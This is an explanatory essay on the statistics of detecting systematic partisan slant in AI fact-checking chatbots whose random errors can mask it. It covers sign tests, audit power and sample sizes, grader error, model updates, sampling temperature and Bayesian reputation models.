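# How random errors can hide a system's systematic slant

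## Random error, slant and what it means to detect one

Statisticians divide the mistakes of anything that judges repeatedly, such as a court, a referee, an opinion poll or a computer program, into random error and slant. Random error, or noise, consists of mistakes that favour no side on average. Slant is systematic error that favours one side, whatever its cause, intended or not. Most real systems have both. Whether a lot of random error makes a slant harder to notice is a question of both statistics and psychology. No experiment appears to have varied random error and slant together and measured how often people notice the slant, so any answer has to rely on partial evidence from several fields.

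A hypothetical fact-checking chatbot answers 1,000 questions about statements by politicians from parties A and B, and gets 100 wrong. Its error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong in either direction, is 10%. Eighty of the mistakes have no political pattern, such as misdating a photograph or confusing two ministers with the same surname. Forty of these help party A and 40 help party B. The other 20 all help party A, because the chatbot accepts a false claim by A or rejects a true one by B. A direction count, which tallies errors by the side they favour, gives 60 for A and 40 for B.

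Such chatbots exist, and they make many mistakes. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1,671,841 fact-check requests that users of X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok and Perplexity agreed with human fact-checkers in 54.5% and 57.7% of ratings respectively, while the human checkers agreed with one another in 64.0%. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting the claims it was checking to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It found, among other errors, that a model had described a fake council poster as official, the sort of mistake that need not favour any party.

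### Splitting error into two parts

When a judgment is a number, the split is exact. Suppose the chatbot scores claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and count each error as positive if it helps party A and negative if it helps party B. Over four claims the errors are +12, −8, +12 and −8. Their average is +2, which is the slant, or in statistical language the bias. Every error lies 10 points from that average, so the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is 100. The mean squared error is the average of 144, 64, 144 and 64, which is 104, and

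mean squared error = bias² + variance = 2² + 100 = 104.

The slant accounts for 4 of the 104 points of mean squared error. Removing it would reduce that error by less than 4%, so anyone who watched only overall accuracy would hardly see a difference. Over thousands of claims, though, the random 10-point swings cancel out, leaving the 2-point slant.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein brought this vocabulary to a wide readership in their 2021 book *Noise*. An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes four teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, and another's cluster tightly to one side of it. A third team scatters its shots around the centre, and the fourth scatters them around a point off to one side, as the chatbot does. Someone who sees only the back of the target, where there is no bull's-eye, can tell which teams scatter their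 shots but not which are off centre. So anyone can measure noise without knowing the truth. If the chatbot gives opposite answers to the same question on two days, one answer is wrong, even if the user doesn't know which. To find a slant, an observer needs a list of correct verdicts or a substitute for one, such as paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the party named.

Noise in this sense is variability between judgments of the same case. The 80 patternless mistakes are a slightly wider category because they can include errors that don't vary. For example, the chatbot might give the same photograph the same wrong date every time, and the 80 mistakes together would still favour nobody.

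A finding that a language model's errors are mostly variance does not rule out a slant. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 answers to each question from several models and divided the error on each question into squared bias and variance. Their bias is a consistent pull towards a particular wrong answer, relative to a known target, rather than a pull towards one side across many questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also objects that their main measure sets bias to zero and counts all of a question's error as variance whenever the model's most frequent answer is correct. Suppose the chatbot answers one question 30 times, gets it right 21 times and errs in party A's favour the other nine. The measure would attribute nearly all of that error to variance, even though every mistake favours party A.

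### Why one wrong answer settles nothing

Suppose the chatbot declares a true statement by a party B politician false. The error helps party A, but it could be one of the 40 random errors that happened to fall that way or one of the 20 slanted ones. The verdict alone doesn't show which, because a slant is a property of a series of answers. Even an observer who knew the exact make-up of the 1,000 answers could only put the odds at two to one that this error was random. At the shooting range, one hole to the left of the bull's-eye could come from a bent gunsight or an unsteady hand, while five holes close together on the left point to the gunsight.

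In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, the psychologists Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in detecting discrimination. A bystander may see a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant without knowing how that civil servant treats everyone else.

Kahneman said something close to the opposite in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He held that people can recognise bias in a single decision, whereas noise is by definition a statistical phenomenon, and gave the example of a woman whom an employer does not hire because she is a woman. His remark fairly describes how people react to single cases, but it is a poor guide to what a single case can prove, because his example supplies the cause along with the outcome. Someone who knows the employer's reason has evidence beyond the decision, perhaps a remark or a memo, while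 someone who has only the rejection letter does not. Similarly, one chatbot answer might be enough to show bias if its explanation cited the speaker's party as grounds for disbelief, but a wrong verdict alone would not be.

A long series can also mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Renault and colleagues found that both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier work. That tally includes correct verdicts, whereas a direction count includes only errors. If one party's accounts post a larger share of false claims, which statisticians call a higher base rate, a chatbot with no slant will reject more of their posts.

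### Two ways to hide a slant, and a rival prediction

Random error could hide a slant by weakening the statistical evidence for it in the series. In the example, the errors split 60 to 40. If the chatbot's makers eliminated 60 of the 80 patternless mistakes and left the slanted ones alone, the split would become 30 to 10. The slant would be the same size but much easier to see. An observer who collects ten errors from the original chatbot can expect a split of about six to four, but ten tosses of a fair coin produce at least six heads 38% of the time. A larger sample would make the slant easier to distinguish from chance.

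The argument assumes that slanted errors are separate from random ones, which need not be true. In *Reducing Discrimination*, Axt and Lai describe an employer who misjudges 20 of 50 male applicants and 20 of 50 female ones. Three quarters of the errors about men favour the applicant, and three quarters of those about women go against her, so 15 men and five women get jobs they do not merit. If better information cuts the errors to four for each sex and the proportions stay the same, three such men and one such woman get jobs. Here the same slant affects all the errors, so a higher error rate gives an observer more slanted cases to count. Random errors can hide a slant when carelessness and slant have different sources, but they are much less likely to do so when the slant influences which way the careless errors go.

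Random error could also hide a slant by affecting how people interpret the errors they see. A user who has watched the chatbot misdate photographs can attribute its wrongful rejection of a party B claim to the same general unreliability, and for most individual errors that explanation is correct. A user who remembers an error that hurt party A also has a reason to think the chatbot impartial. An observer could therefore have enough evidence to establish the slant and still dismiss each error as a random mistake. This depends on people forgiving errors, and many seem to. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)*, 49% of participants said that their experience of language models' fabrications had not changed their trust.

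The rival prediction is that people become more cautious when they see a system make errors. The best-known evidence for this is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, participants played an admissions officer who forecasts how well business students will do. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model forecast had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even after watching it outperform a human forecaster. This suggests that users would lose trust in a chatbot that often makes errors, check its answers and discover the slant.

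These experiments directly support only the first step of that chain. Dietvorst and his co-authors measured which forecaster people preferred, and a user can abandon a chatbot as sloppy without suspecting it of partisanship. It is less certain that distrust leads people to check a chatbot's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors (2026)*, a review, cites a large experiment in which people overrelied less on answers when the wrong explanations for them contained inconsistencies, which supports the rival prediction. *Verification Without Distrust (2026)* raises the possibility that people check chatbots out of routine, however much they trust them; if so, people who lose trust need not check more. Checking also corrects one answer at a time, so it exposes a slant only to someone who remembers which side each error helped.

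### What users see and what auditors see

Users are badly placed to keep such a tally. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 recorded conversations, or about five pairs per conversation. At an error rate of 10%, five answers contain no mistakes 59% of the time. The example's slanted errors occur on average once in 50 answers, or ten conversations. When the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. Biswas and Lin could observe only questions put to the same assistant, and their records do not show whether anyone checked elsewhere. A regular user might build up hundreds of answers over a year, but would have to learn which were wrong and keep count.

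An auditor runs a planned test of a system's outputs to look for a stated fault. The auditor can put thousands of claims with known answers to the chatbot, repeat each one, and count the errors in each direction, a count that no user has. Asking more questions counters statistical hiding but takes more work. It does less against interpretive hiding, unless the auditor decides before the test how lopsided the count must be to qualify as a slant.

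### Sensitivity and response threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to detect something from the readiness to report it. The theory assumes that the amount of evidence an observer gets from each case varies by chance. Cases with a real signal yield more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The response threshold, or criterion, is the amount of evidence the observer requires before answering yes. Jakob and colleagues apply both measures to judgments of discrimination. Here, sensitivity is how well an observer tells cases with evidence of unfairness from cases without it, and the threshold is how much evidence the observer needs before calling a decision discriminatory.

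Both quantities follow from two proportions, the hit rate H (how often the observer says yes when the signal is present) and the false alarm rate F (how often when it is absent):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The entry on the theory in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people in a test of memory for faces, and the numbers carry over to chatbots. Let two reviewers each examine 25 slanted chatbots and 25 fair ones. One reviewer flags 84% of the slanted chatbots and 16% of the fair ones. The other flags 98% and 50%. The first has more correct verdicts overall, 84% against 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. They see equally well, and the second reviewer accuses more readily.

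Under the theory, the competing accounts lead to different predictions. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a fall in sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter threshold lowers both. For a chatbot whose random errors increase, this gives the following pattern.

| Effect of more random error | Slanted chatbots flagged | Fair chatbots flagged |
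|---|---|---|
| Weaker evidence (lower sensitivity) | fewer | more |
| Innocent explanation (higher threshold) | fewer | fewer |
| General suspicion (lower threshold) | more | more |

If a study shows people only slanted systems and asks whether they noticed anything, its results can't distinguish between the top two rows. A "no" also doesn't prove that nothing registered. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues flashed an unexpected red line while people were judging the lengths of the arms of a cross. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% still correctly reported which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A brief red line is very different from a political slant, but the yes-or-no question has the same weakness in both cases. A user who reports no slant might do better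 than chance if asked which party the chatbot's mistakes tend to help.

Kahneman and his co-authors argue that public discussion of error focuses on bias and overlooks noise. "Bias is the star of the show", they write, and Sunstein, in a University of Chicago podcast, called noise "a more invisible enemy". Executives at one insurance company, for example, expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, when the real figure was 55%. Noise could still hide a particular slant in a particular system, because their claim is about which kind of error people think of when they discuss bad judgment in general. But the claim does bear on the threshold. Kahneman thought bias appeals to people because it offers a cause, which noise does not. If that appeal is strong, people will tend to see partisanship in a chatbot whose errors are only random, and frequent random errors would then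 bring accusations of slant against fair systems as well as slanted ones.

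## How random error weakens the statistical evidence of a slant

Even an observer who graded every answer correctly and counted every error would miss some slants, because the count varies by chance. The observer's chance of detecting a slant can be calculated, and it falls as random errors accumulate.

### The direction count

A chatbot might make k slanted errors, which all help party A, and m random errors, each equally likely to help party A or party B. The random errors cancel on average, so the errors that help A outnumber those that help B by an average of k.

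A fair chatbot with the same number of errors has an expected difference of zero, but it will rarely land exactly there. Each of its errors moves the difference up or down by one and so has a variance of 1. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the difference a variance of m + k and a standard deviation of √(m + k). Dividing the slanted chatbot's expected difference by that standard deviation gives the expected test statistic:

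z = k / √(m + k)

Statisticians call this the sign test. By convention, they treat a result as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time with a fair system. The expected z also roughly equals the d′ of an auditor who relies on the count alone.

Random errors appear only in the denominator, so they can only weaken the evidence:

| Slanted errors | Random errors | Expected split, A to B | Expected z |
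|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 to 0 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 to 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 to 40 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 to 50 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 220 to 200 | 1.0 |

The fact-checking chatbot with 100 errors in 1,000 answers is in the third row, at the conventional threshold for significance. An exact calculation puts it just short of significance, because 100 tosses of a fair coin split 60 to 40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time. The actual count also varies around its expected value, so an auditor who checked 1,000 answers would find a significant slant only about half the time.

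That probability is the audit's statistical power. It depends on how large the true effect is relative to the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples. According to *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), power is 17% when the true effect is one standard error from zero, 50% at two standard errors, and 80%, the usual target in public health research, at 2.8. With 20 slanted errors, an auditor therefore reaches 80% power only if there are no more than about 30 random ones. With 400 random errors, the auditor would miss the slant about five times in six.

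The formula also shows how many answers an auditor must check. Let s be the share of all answers that contain a slanted error, and r the overall error rate. In n answers there are sn slanted errors and rn errors in total, so z = s√(n/r), and setting z to 2.8 gives

n ≈ 7.84 r / s².

If 2% of answers contain a slanted error, the auditor needs about 780 answers to detect the slant at an error rate of 4%, 1,960 at 10% and 8,230 at 42%. The number needed grows in proportion to the error rate, but it grows much faster as the slant shrinks. Halving the slanted share to 1%, with the error rate still at 10%, raises the number from 1,960 to 7,840.

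If an audit uses a smaller sample than these numbers require and finds no slant, the system may still have one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proves a similar result for linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of bias in a model's internal activations. Below a certain signal strength, no result from such an audit can establish whether the model lacks the bias or the audit was too small to detect it. The required sample size again grows with the inverse square of the signal strength.

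All these figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent. If the chatbot's 100 errors came from 25 bad sources that each produced four errors in the same direction, the standard deviation of the count would double and z would fall from 2 to 1.

### Comparing error rates between two sides

A direction count is also valid only if the questions give the chatbot equal chances to err each way. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of each party's true claims, and the auditor's list contains 700 true claims by party A and 300 by party B. Then 70 errors hurt A and 30 hurt B, and z is 4, although the chatbot treats the parties alike. Comparing error rates avoids this problem, because the rate is 10% for both parties.

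Let p₁ be the share of party A's true claims that the chatbot wrongly rejects, and p₂ the same share for party B. To detect the gap with 80% power at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

n per side ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

true claims from each party. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 secures the 80% power, and p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is either right or wrong. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, derive a general version for comparisons between groups.

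If the chatbot wrongly rejects 2% of A's true claims and 7% of B's, the auditor needs about 270 claims per side. If the rates are 30% and 35%, the auditor needs about 1,370, five times as many for the same five-point gap. The increase comes entirely from the variance terms, which are much larger near 30% than near 2%.

That comparison holds the gap fixed while the errors increase. If the slant determines the direction of careless errors, as in Axt and Lai's hiring example, the gap may widen as the error rate rises. If error rates of 2% and 7% both rise fivefold, to 10% and 35%, detecting the gap takes only about 40 claims per side.

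An auditor may decide that a small gap is tolerable and test only whether the real gap exceeds it. Singh and colleagues' formula subtracts the tolerated gap from the denominator before squaring, so accepting a two-point difference raises the number of claims needed from 270 to about 740, and from 1,370 to about 3,810.

The number of samples needed also depends on the measure. In their example of a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many samples as comparing how often each group got a positive prediction, right or wrong. The second comparison can be made without knowing which predictions were right. For a fact-checking chatbot, though, it would mean comparing how often each party's claims are rejected, which also depends on what share of them are false.

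### Mistakes by the grader

So far the auditor has known which answers were wrong. In practice a person or another AI model has to grade them, and graders make mistakes of their own. Suppose the grader mislabels a share e of answers, and is equally likely to mark a right answer wrong as a wrong one right. If the true error rate is p, the grader correctly flags (1 − e)p of the answers and wrongly flags e(1 − p), so the observed rate is

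(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one side's observed rate from the other's removes the first e and leaves (1 − 2e)(p₁ − p₂). A grader who is wrong 10% of the time shrinks a five-point gap to four points, and one who is wrong 20% of the time shrinks it to three. Grading mistakes also raise both observed error rates, which adds variance. Putting the observed rates into the sample-size formula gives these requirements:

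| Answers the grader mislabels | Claims per side, 2% against 7% | Claims per side, 30% against 35% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 270 | 1,370 |
| 10% | 1,150 | 2,250 |
| 20% | 3,050 | 4,160 |

Random error in the measurement can hide a slant much as random error in the system does. With perfect grading, detecting a slant takes a fifth as many claims for an accurate chatbot as for the error-prone one, but it takes nearly three quarters as many if the grader is wrong 20% of the time.

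Random error weakens the direction count in the same way. If a grader mislabels 10% of the answers from the chatbot with 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the grader misses ten real errors and adds 90 false ones, so half of the answers on the resulting list of errors are correct. If the false errors fall evenly between the parties, the expected z drops from 2.0 to 1.3.

Mislabelling rates of this size are plausible for political claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If the checkers had rated every post either "true" or "false", and had erred independently and equally often, that rate would mean each was wrong about 28% of the time.

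The real rate is probably lower, because many disagreements about posts are matters of degree. In *@Grok Is This True?* the two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, but one called a post true and the other false in only 13.6% of cases. Wack and Warren found a similar pattern when two people classified Grok's conclusions in 100 replies. The two people agreed on 84% of replies across four categories, and on 99% of those that both had classified as a verdict of true or false. An auditor could discard the doubtful cases to get more reliable labels, but the sample would be smaller.

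An auditor who knows the grading error rate e can correct for the mistakes by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2e, which restores the gap's size on average. But the division also increases the chance variation by the same factor, so the evidence for a slant gets no stronger.

The auditor must usually estimate e as well, by comparing the grader's labels with more reliable ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many human labels are needed with an AI grader that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In one of their cases, narrowing the estimate of a single accuracy rate to a range of less than ten percentage points took about 200 human-labelled answers, even with an unlimited supply of AI-graded ones. Ten points is twice the five-point gap in the example. Human labels also contain errors, and *From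 Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the estimate of the AI grader's reliability.

The simple correction fails if the grader's mistakes are lopsided. A grader who marks 10% of correct answers about party A as wrong, but only 5% of those about party B, creates a gap of nearly five points where none exists. An AI judge could also create a false gap by labeling merely noisy text as biased.

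### Many possible directions

The calculations also assume that the auditor knew in advance which two sides to compare. A chatbot could favour a party, a country, a sex, a religion or an age group, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons on a fair system, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each test has to meet a 0.25% standard, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.02. The 60-to-40 split now falls well short of the threshold. To keep 80% power, the auditor needs nearly twice as many cases. Detecting the gap between 2% and 7%, for example, takes about 500 claims per side instead of 270.

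A strong slant can meet the stricter standard if the audit is large. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six pitches. The models gave more money to founders from elite universities, and this premium remained significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch after a correction for multiple testing. All three exceptions involved the same model.

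A user who happens to notice a pattern has much weaker evidence of a slant. Suppose the user has seen ten random errors and would notice any grouping in which at least eight of them helped the same side. A single grouping chosen beforehand has an 11% chance of looking this lopsided. If the user could have noticed any of 20 independent groupings, the chance that at least one looks this lopsided is about 90%. The ten errors that suggested the pattern can't also confirm it, so the user would have to collect new ones.

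### Exaggerated and reversed slants

Small, noisy audits miss most slants and misdescribe many of those they find. Gelman and Carlin name two ways a significant result can mislead. The type M (magnitude) error is the average factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the true effect. The type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

A statistically significant direction count can exaggerate a slant. The chatbot with 20 slanted and 400 random errors has a true imbalance of 20, but with 420 errors the smallest significant imbalance is 42, a split of 231 to 189. Anyone who checks 1,000 answers and gets a significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate the slant by a factor of more than two. By Gelman and Carlin's formulas, the average exaggeration is a factor of about 2.5, while only about 1% of significant results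 point to the wrong party.

With 100 answers, the direction of the measured slant also becomes unreliable. The chatbot makes about 42 errors, with a true imbalance of two, but a result needs an imbalance of at least 14 to be significant. Only about 6% of such checks reach that threshold. Those that do exaggerate the slant seven- or eightfold on average, and nearly one in five wrongly points to party B. If 1,000 users each checked 100 answers and posted only significant results, roughly 60 would post, and around 11 of them would say the chatbot favours the party it disadvantages.

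Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a published study in which women's voting preferences before the 2012 US election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They considered a difference of two points to be at the upper end of what was plausible, because polls had moved very little during the campaign. If the true difference was two points, a study of this design would have 6% power, its significant results would exaggerate the difference 9.7 times on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

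They find that exaggeration generally becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) likewise concludes that sign errors are very unlikely once power exceeds 30%, though estimates can still be much too large. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that exaggeration also occurs in comparisons of language-processing systems, and that it grows as test sets get smaller and as the true difference between two systems shrinks.

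*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would count as significant. This is a fair point for the direction count. Calculating a type M error requires a guess at the true slant. The critical imbalance of 42 in 420 errors can be calculated without one, and it already shows that a small slant cannot produce an accurate significant result. The dispute is over which statistic to use, since critics and supporters of the measures both accept that selecting significant results inflates the estimates.

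### Does random error average out?

Enough independent answers will reveal a slant of any size, despite random error. In 1,000 answers from the chatbot with 400 random errors, those errors typically produce a chance imbalance of about 20, as large as the slant itself. In 100,000 answers, the 40,000 random errors typically produce a chance imbalance of about 200, but the slant contributes 2,000 and the expected z is nearly 10. The slant's contribution grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the chance imbalance grows only with the square root of that number. Averaging many election polls similarly removes chance error and leaves whatever error the polls share.

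A slant can be detected despite random error if there are enough cases, but a single user rarely collects enough. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. In their data, 76.8% of users prompted it only once and 1.46% prompted it five or more times. These figures understate individual use, because the exchanges were a random sample and the period was short, but they are still far below the number needed. Someone who asked five factual questions a day would need 13 months to reach 1,960 answers and four and a half years to reach 8,230.

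Users could pool their experience, since Grok's replies on X are public. But Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had just 44 views, so few people see the errors that others receive. A researcher can gather the replies in bulk, as Wack and Warren did with 47,899 requests. Such collections lack a reliable verdict on each claim, however, so the researcher still has to grade the claims.

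Repeated answers to the same question are not independent cases, however many the auditor's budget allows. If the chatbot always gives a certain photograph the same wrong date, 30 answers about that photograph are evidence of only one error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

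Pairing, which means comparing two models problem by problem, reduces the data noise because hard problems are hard for both. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems used to compare models. If the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by at least 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

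Paired prompts apply the same idea to a slant. If the chatbot gets a claim wrong whichever party the prompt names, the pair drops out of the comparison. Only pairs with different outcomes count, and the auditor can apply the sign test to them. Pairing can therefore remove much of the random error that would hide a slant in a simple tally.

The auditor's remaining difficulty is that companies change their models over time. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. By then, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth had the same name, but its premium for elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

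Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities that a model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. Among the ten providers, they detected 2.2 likely changes per service per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Their test picks up any systematic change, including changes of hardware or software, so these rates do not measure how often a slant would have changed.

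On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Updates that keep a model's name can come sooner. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on May 28, 2026, to improve its style and quality. Undisclosed changes are worse for auditors because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, they weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system people are using.

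How much this matters depends on the audit. Facchini made 248,400 requests in three rounds, which was feasible because an investment decision needs no grading. An audit in which people must judge thousands of political claims takes longer, and the model may change before they finish. Facchini's results weaken the objection that model changes make auditing hopeless, because all 16 model-runs, including those of replacement models, favoured founders from elite universities. An auditor could combine evidence from successive versions to establish the direction of a slant that stable, though not its current size.

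An auditor cannot pool answers in this way if the slant is temporary. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer attributed two to rogue employees and one to a faulty update. If such a change slants a chatbot's answers for two days, an auditor can use only the answers from those two days.

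### When randomness reveals a leaning

Random variation in a model's answers can also make a slant easier to find. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally draws one at random. Developers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero. The model then always picks the most likely word and gives the same answer every time, apart from small technical fluctuations. Testers like this setting because it makes their results easy to reproduce.

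Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim when the prompt attributes it to party A and a 30% chance when the prompt attributes it to party B. At temperature zero, the chatbot accepts both versions because acceptance is the more likely answer in each case, so comparing the two answers shows no difference. With random draws, the gap between 5% and 30% shows up after about 30 repetitions of each version. Users normally get random draws, so they would be exposed to the slant even though the temperature-zero test missed it.

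Fixed answers can also make a slight leaning look like a firm one, because an option with a 51% chance and one with a 99% chance are both chosen every time. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) measured such leanings by asking a model each question 30 times in separate conversations. Asked for a random digit, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time. Asked to choose at random between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, it favoured Biden. When it could see its earlier answers, its random choices were nearly even, but it still chose Biden when asked for its preference. Someone who saw only a single reply of "Biden" could not have told these cases apart.

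Research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget certain material, offers a close parallel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's likeliest answers suggested that the training had worked, but randomly sampled answers still included correct ones about the books. Retained knowledge is not a slant, but a test that looks only at the likeliest answer misses either one if it shows up less than half the time. According to *Leak@k* (2025), most evaluations of unlearning still rely on the likeliest answer.

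## Models of reputation when a source can make honest mistakes

Unlike an auditor, who can decide in advance how many answers to check, most audiences judge a source as they go along, revising their opinion whenever they find out whether a report was true. Economists model this opinion, the source's reputation, as the probability that the source is honest. They study how long a dishonest source can keep a good reputation, which depends on whether honest sources also make mistakes.

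### When one lie is enough

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who repeatedly has to decide whether to trust an informant with uncertain motives. The informant is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests conflict with the listener's. Both types know the truth. After acting on each report, the listener finds out whether it was true and updates by Bayes' rule:

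new odds of dishonesty = old odds × P(report | truth, dishonest source) / P(report | truth, honest source)

A friend never makes a false report, so a false report tells the listener that the informant is an enemy. A true report lowers the odds that the informant is an enemy or leaves them unchanged, which gives an enemy a reason to be truthful for a while. According to the summary in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the enemy first builds a reputation as a friend and then times the deceit for the greatest gain. The lie may do the listener great harm, but the enemy can't deceive the listener again.

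### When honest sources also err

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, changed one assumption by making the source's information noisy. Their source is a financial journalist who receives an imperfect private signal about an asset in each period and then makes a public announcement. The journalist is either an honest type, who always reports the signal truthfully, or an opportunist, who trades the asset and profits by giving investors the opposite impression of its prospects. Investors see the announcement and then the asset's performance, and update their opinion of the journalist.

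An honest journalist now makes some false announcements, so a false announcement no longer proves dishonesty. If the signal is right 80% of the time, an honest journalist is wrong 20% of the time, and even an opportunist who reversed every signal would be wrong only 80% of the time. A single false announcement can therefore multiply the odds of dishonesty by at most four, and later true ones bring the odds back down. The opportunist can mix lies with enough truth to stay credible. Benabou and Laroque write in their abstract that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

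According to Law (2021), in *Optimal Noise in Asset-Price Manipulation*, investors in Benabou and Laroque's model gradually recognise a manipulator, whose reputation vanishes in the long run unless the source's type can change. The odds that the source is dishonest can grow without limit, but they are still finite after any given number of announcements, so investors are never certain. Noise delays the manipulator's exposure, which allows more lies in the meantime.

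In Law's own model, manipulation lasts for a different reason. The insider can announce any number and adds random noise to the forecast. For example, if the true change in a company's dividend is 0.6, the announcement might be 0.7 or −1.1. Investors know the forecasts are imprecise but keep using them because they still contain useful information, so the manipulation lasts without the noise hiding it.

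### How long exposure takes

We can calculate the delay for a simple slant. Suppose a fact-checker rules on disputes between parties A and B, each of which is right half the time. An honest checker rules correctly in 80% of disputes, whichever party is right. A slanted checker has the same information but rules for A in 20% of the disputes where an honest checker would rule for B. The audience eventually learns who was right.

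| Ruling | Party in the right | Honest checker | Slanted checker | Odds of slant multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for A | A | 40% | 42% | 1.05 |
| for A | B | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| for B | B | 40% | 32% | 0.8 |
| for B | A | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |

The slanted checker is right in 74% of disputes. An audience that records only whether each ruling was right or wrong multiplies the odds of slant by 26/20 = 1.3 after an error and by 74/80 = 0.925 after a correct ruling. Suppose it begins at even odds and wants odds of 19 to 1, a 95% probability of slant. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the total needed is ln 19 = 2.94. With a slanted checker, the average gain per ruling is

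0.74 ln 0.925 + 0.26 ln 1.3 = 0.0105,

so reaching 19 to 1 takes about 280 rulings on average. An audience that also records direction can use all four rows of the table. Its average gain is

0.42 ln 1.05 + 0.18 ln 1.8 + 0.40 ln 0.8 = 0.0370,

and it needs about 80 rulings. The first audience is slower largely because it misreads errors that help B. It counts them as evidence of slant, when they are evidence against a slant towards A.

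If the checkers' information were perfect, an honest checker would never err, and the slanted one would rule falsely in 10% of disputes. Its first false ruling would come after ten disputes on average and would reveal its slant.

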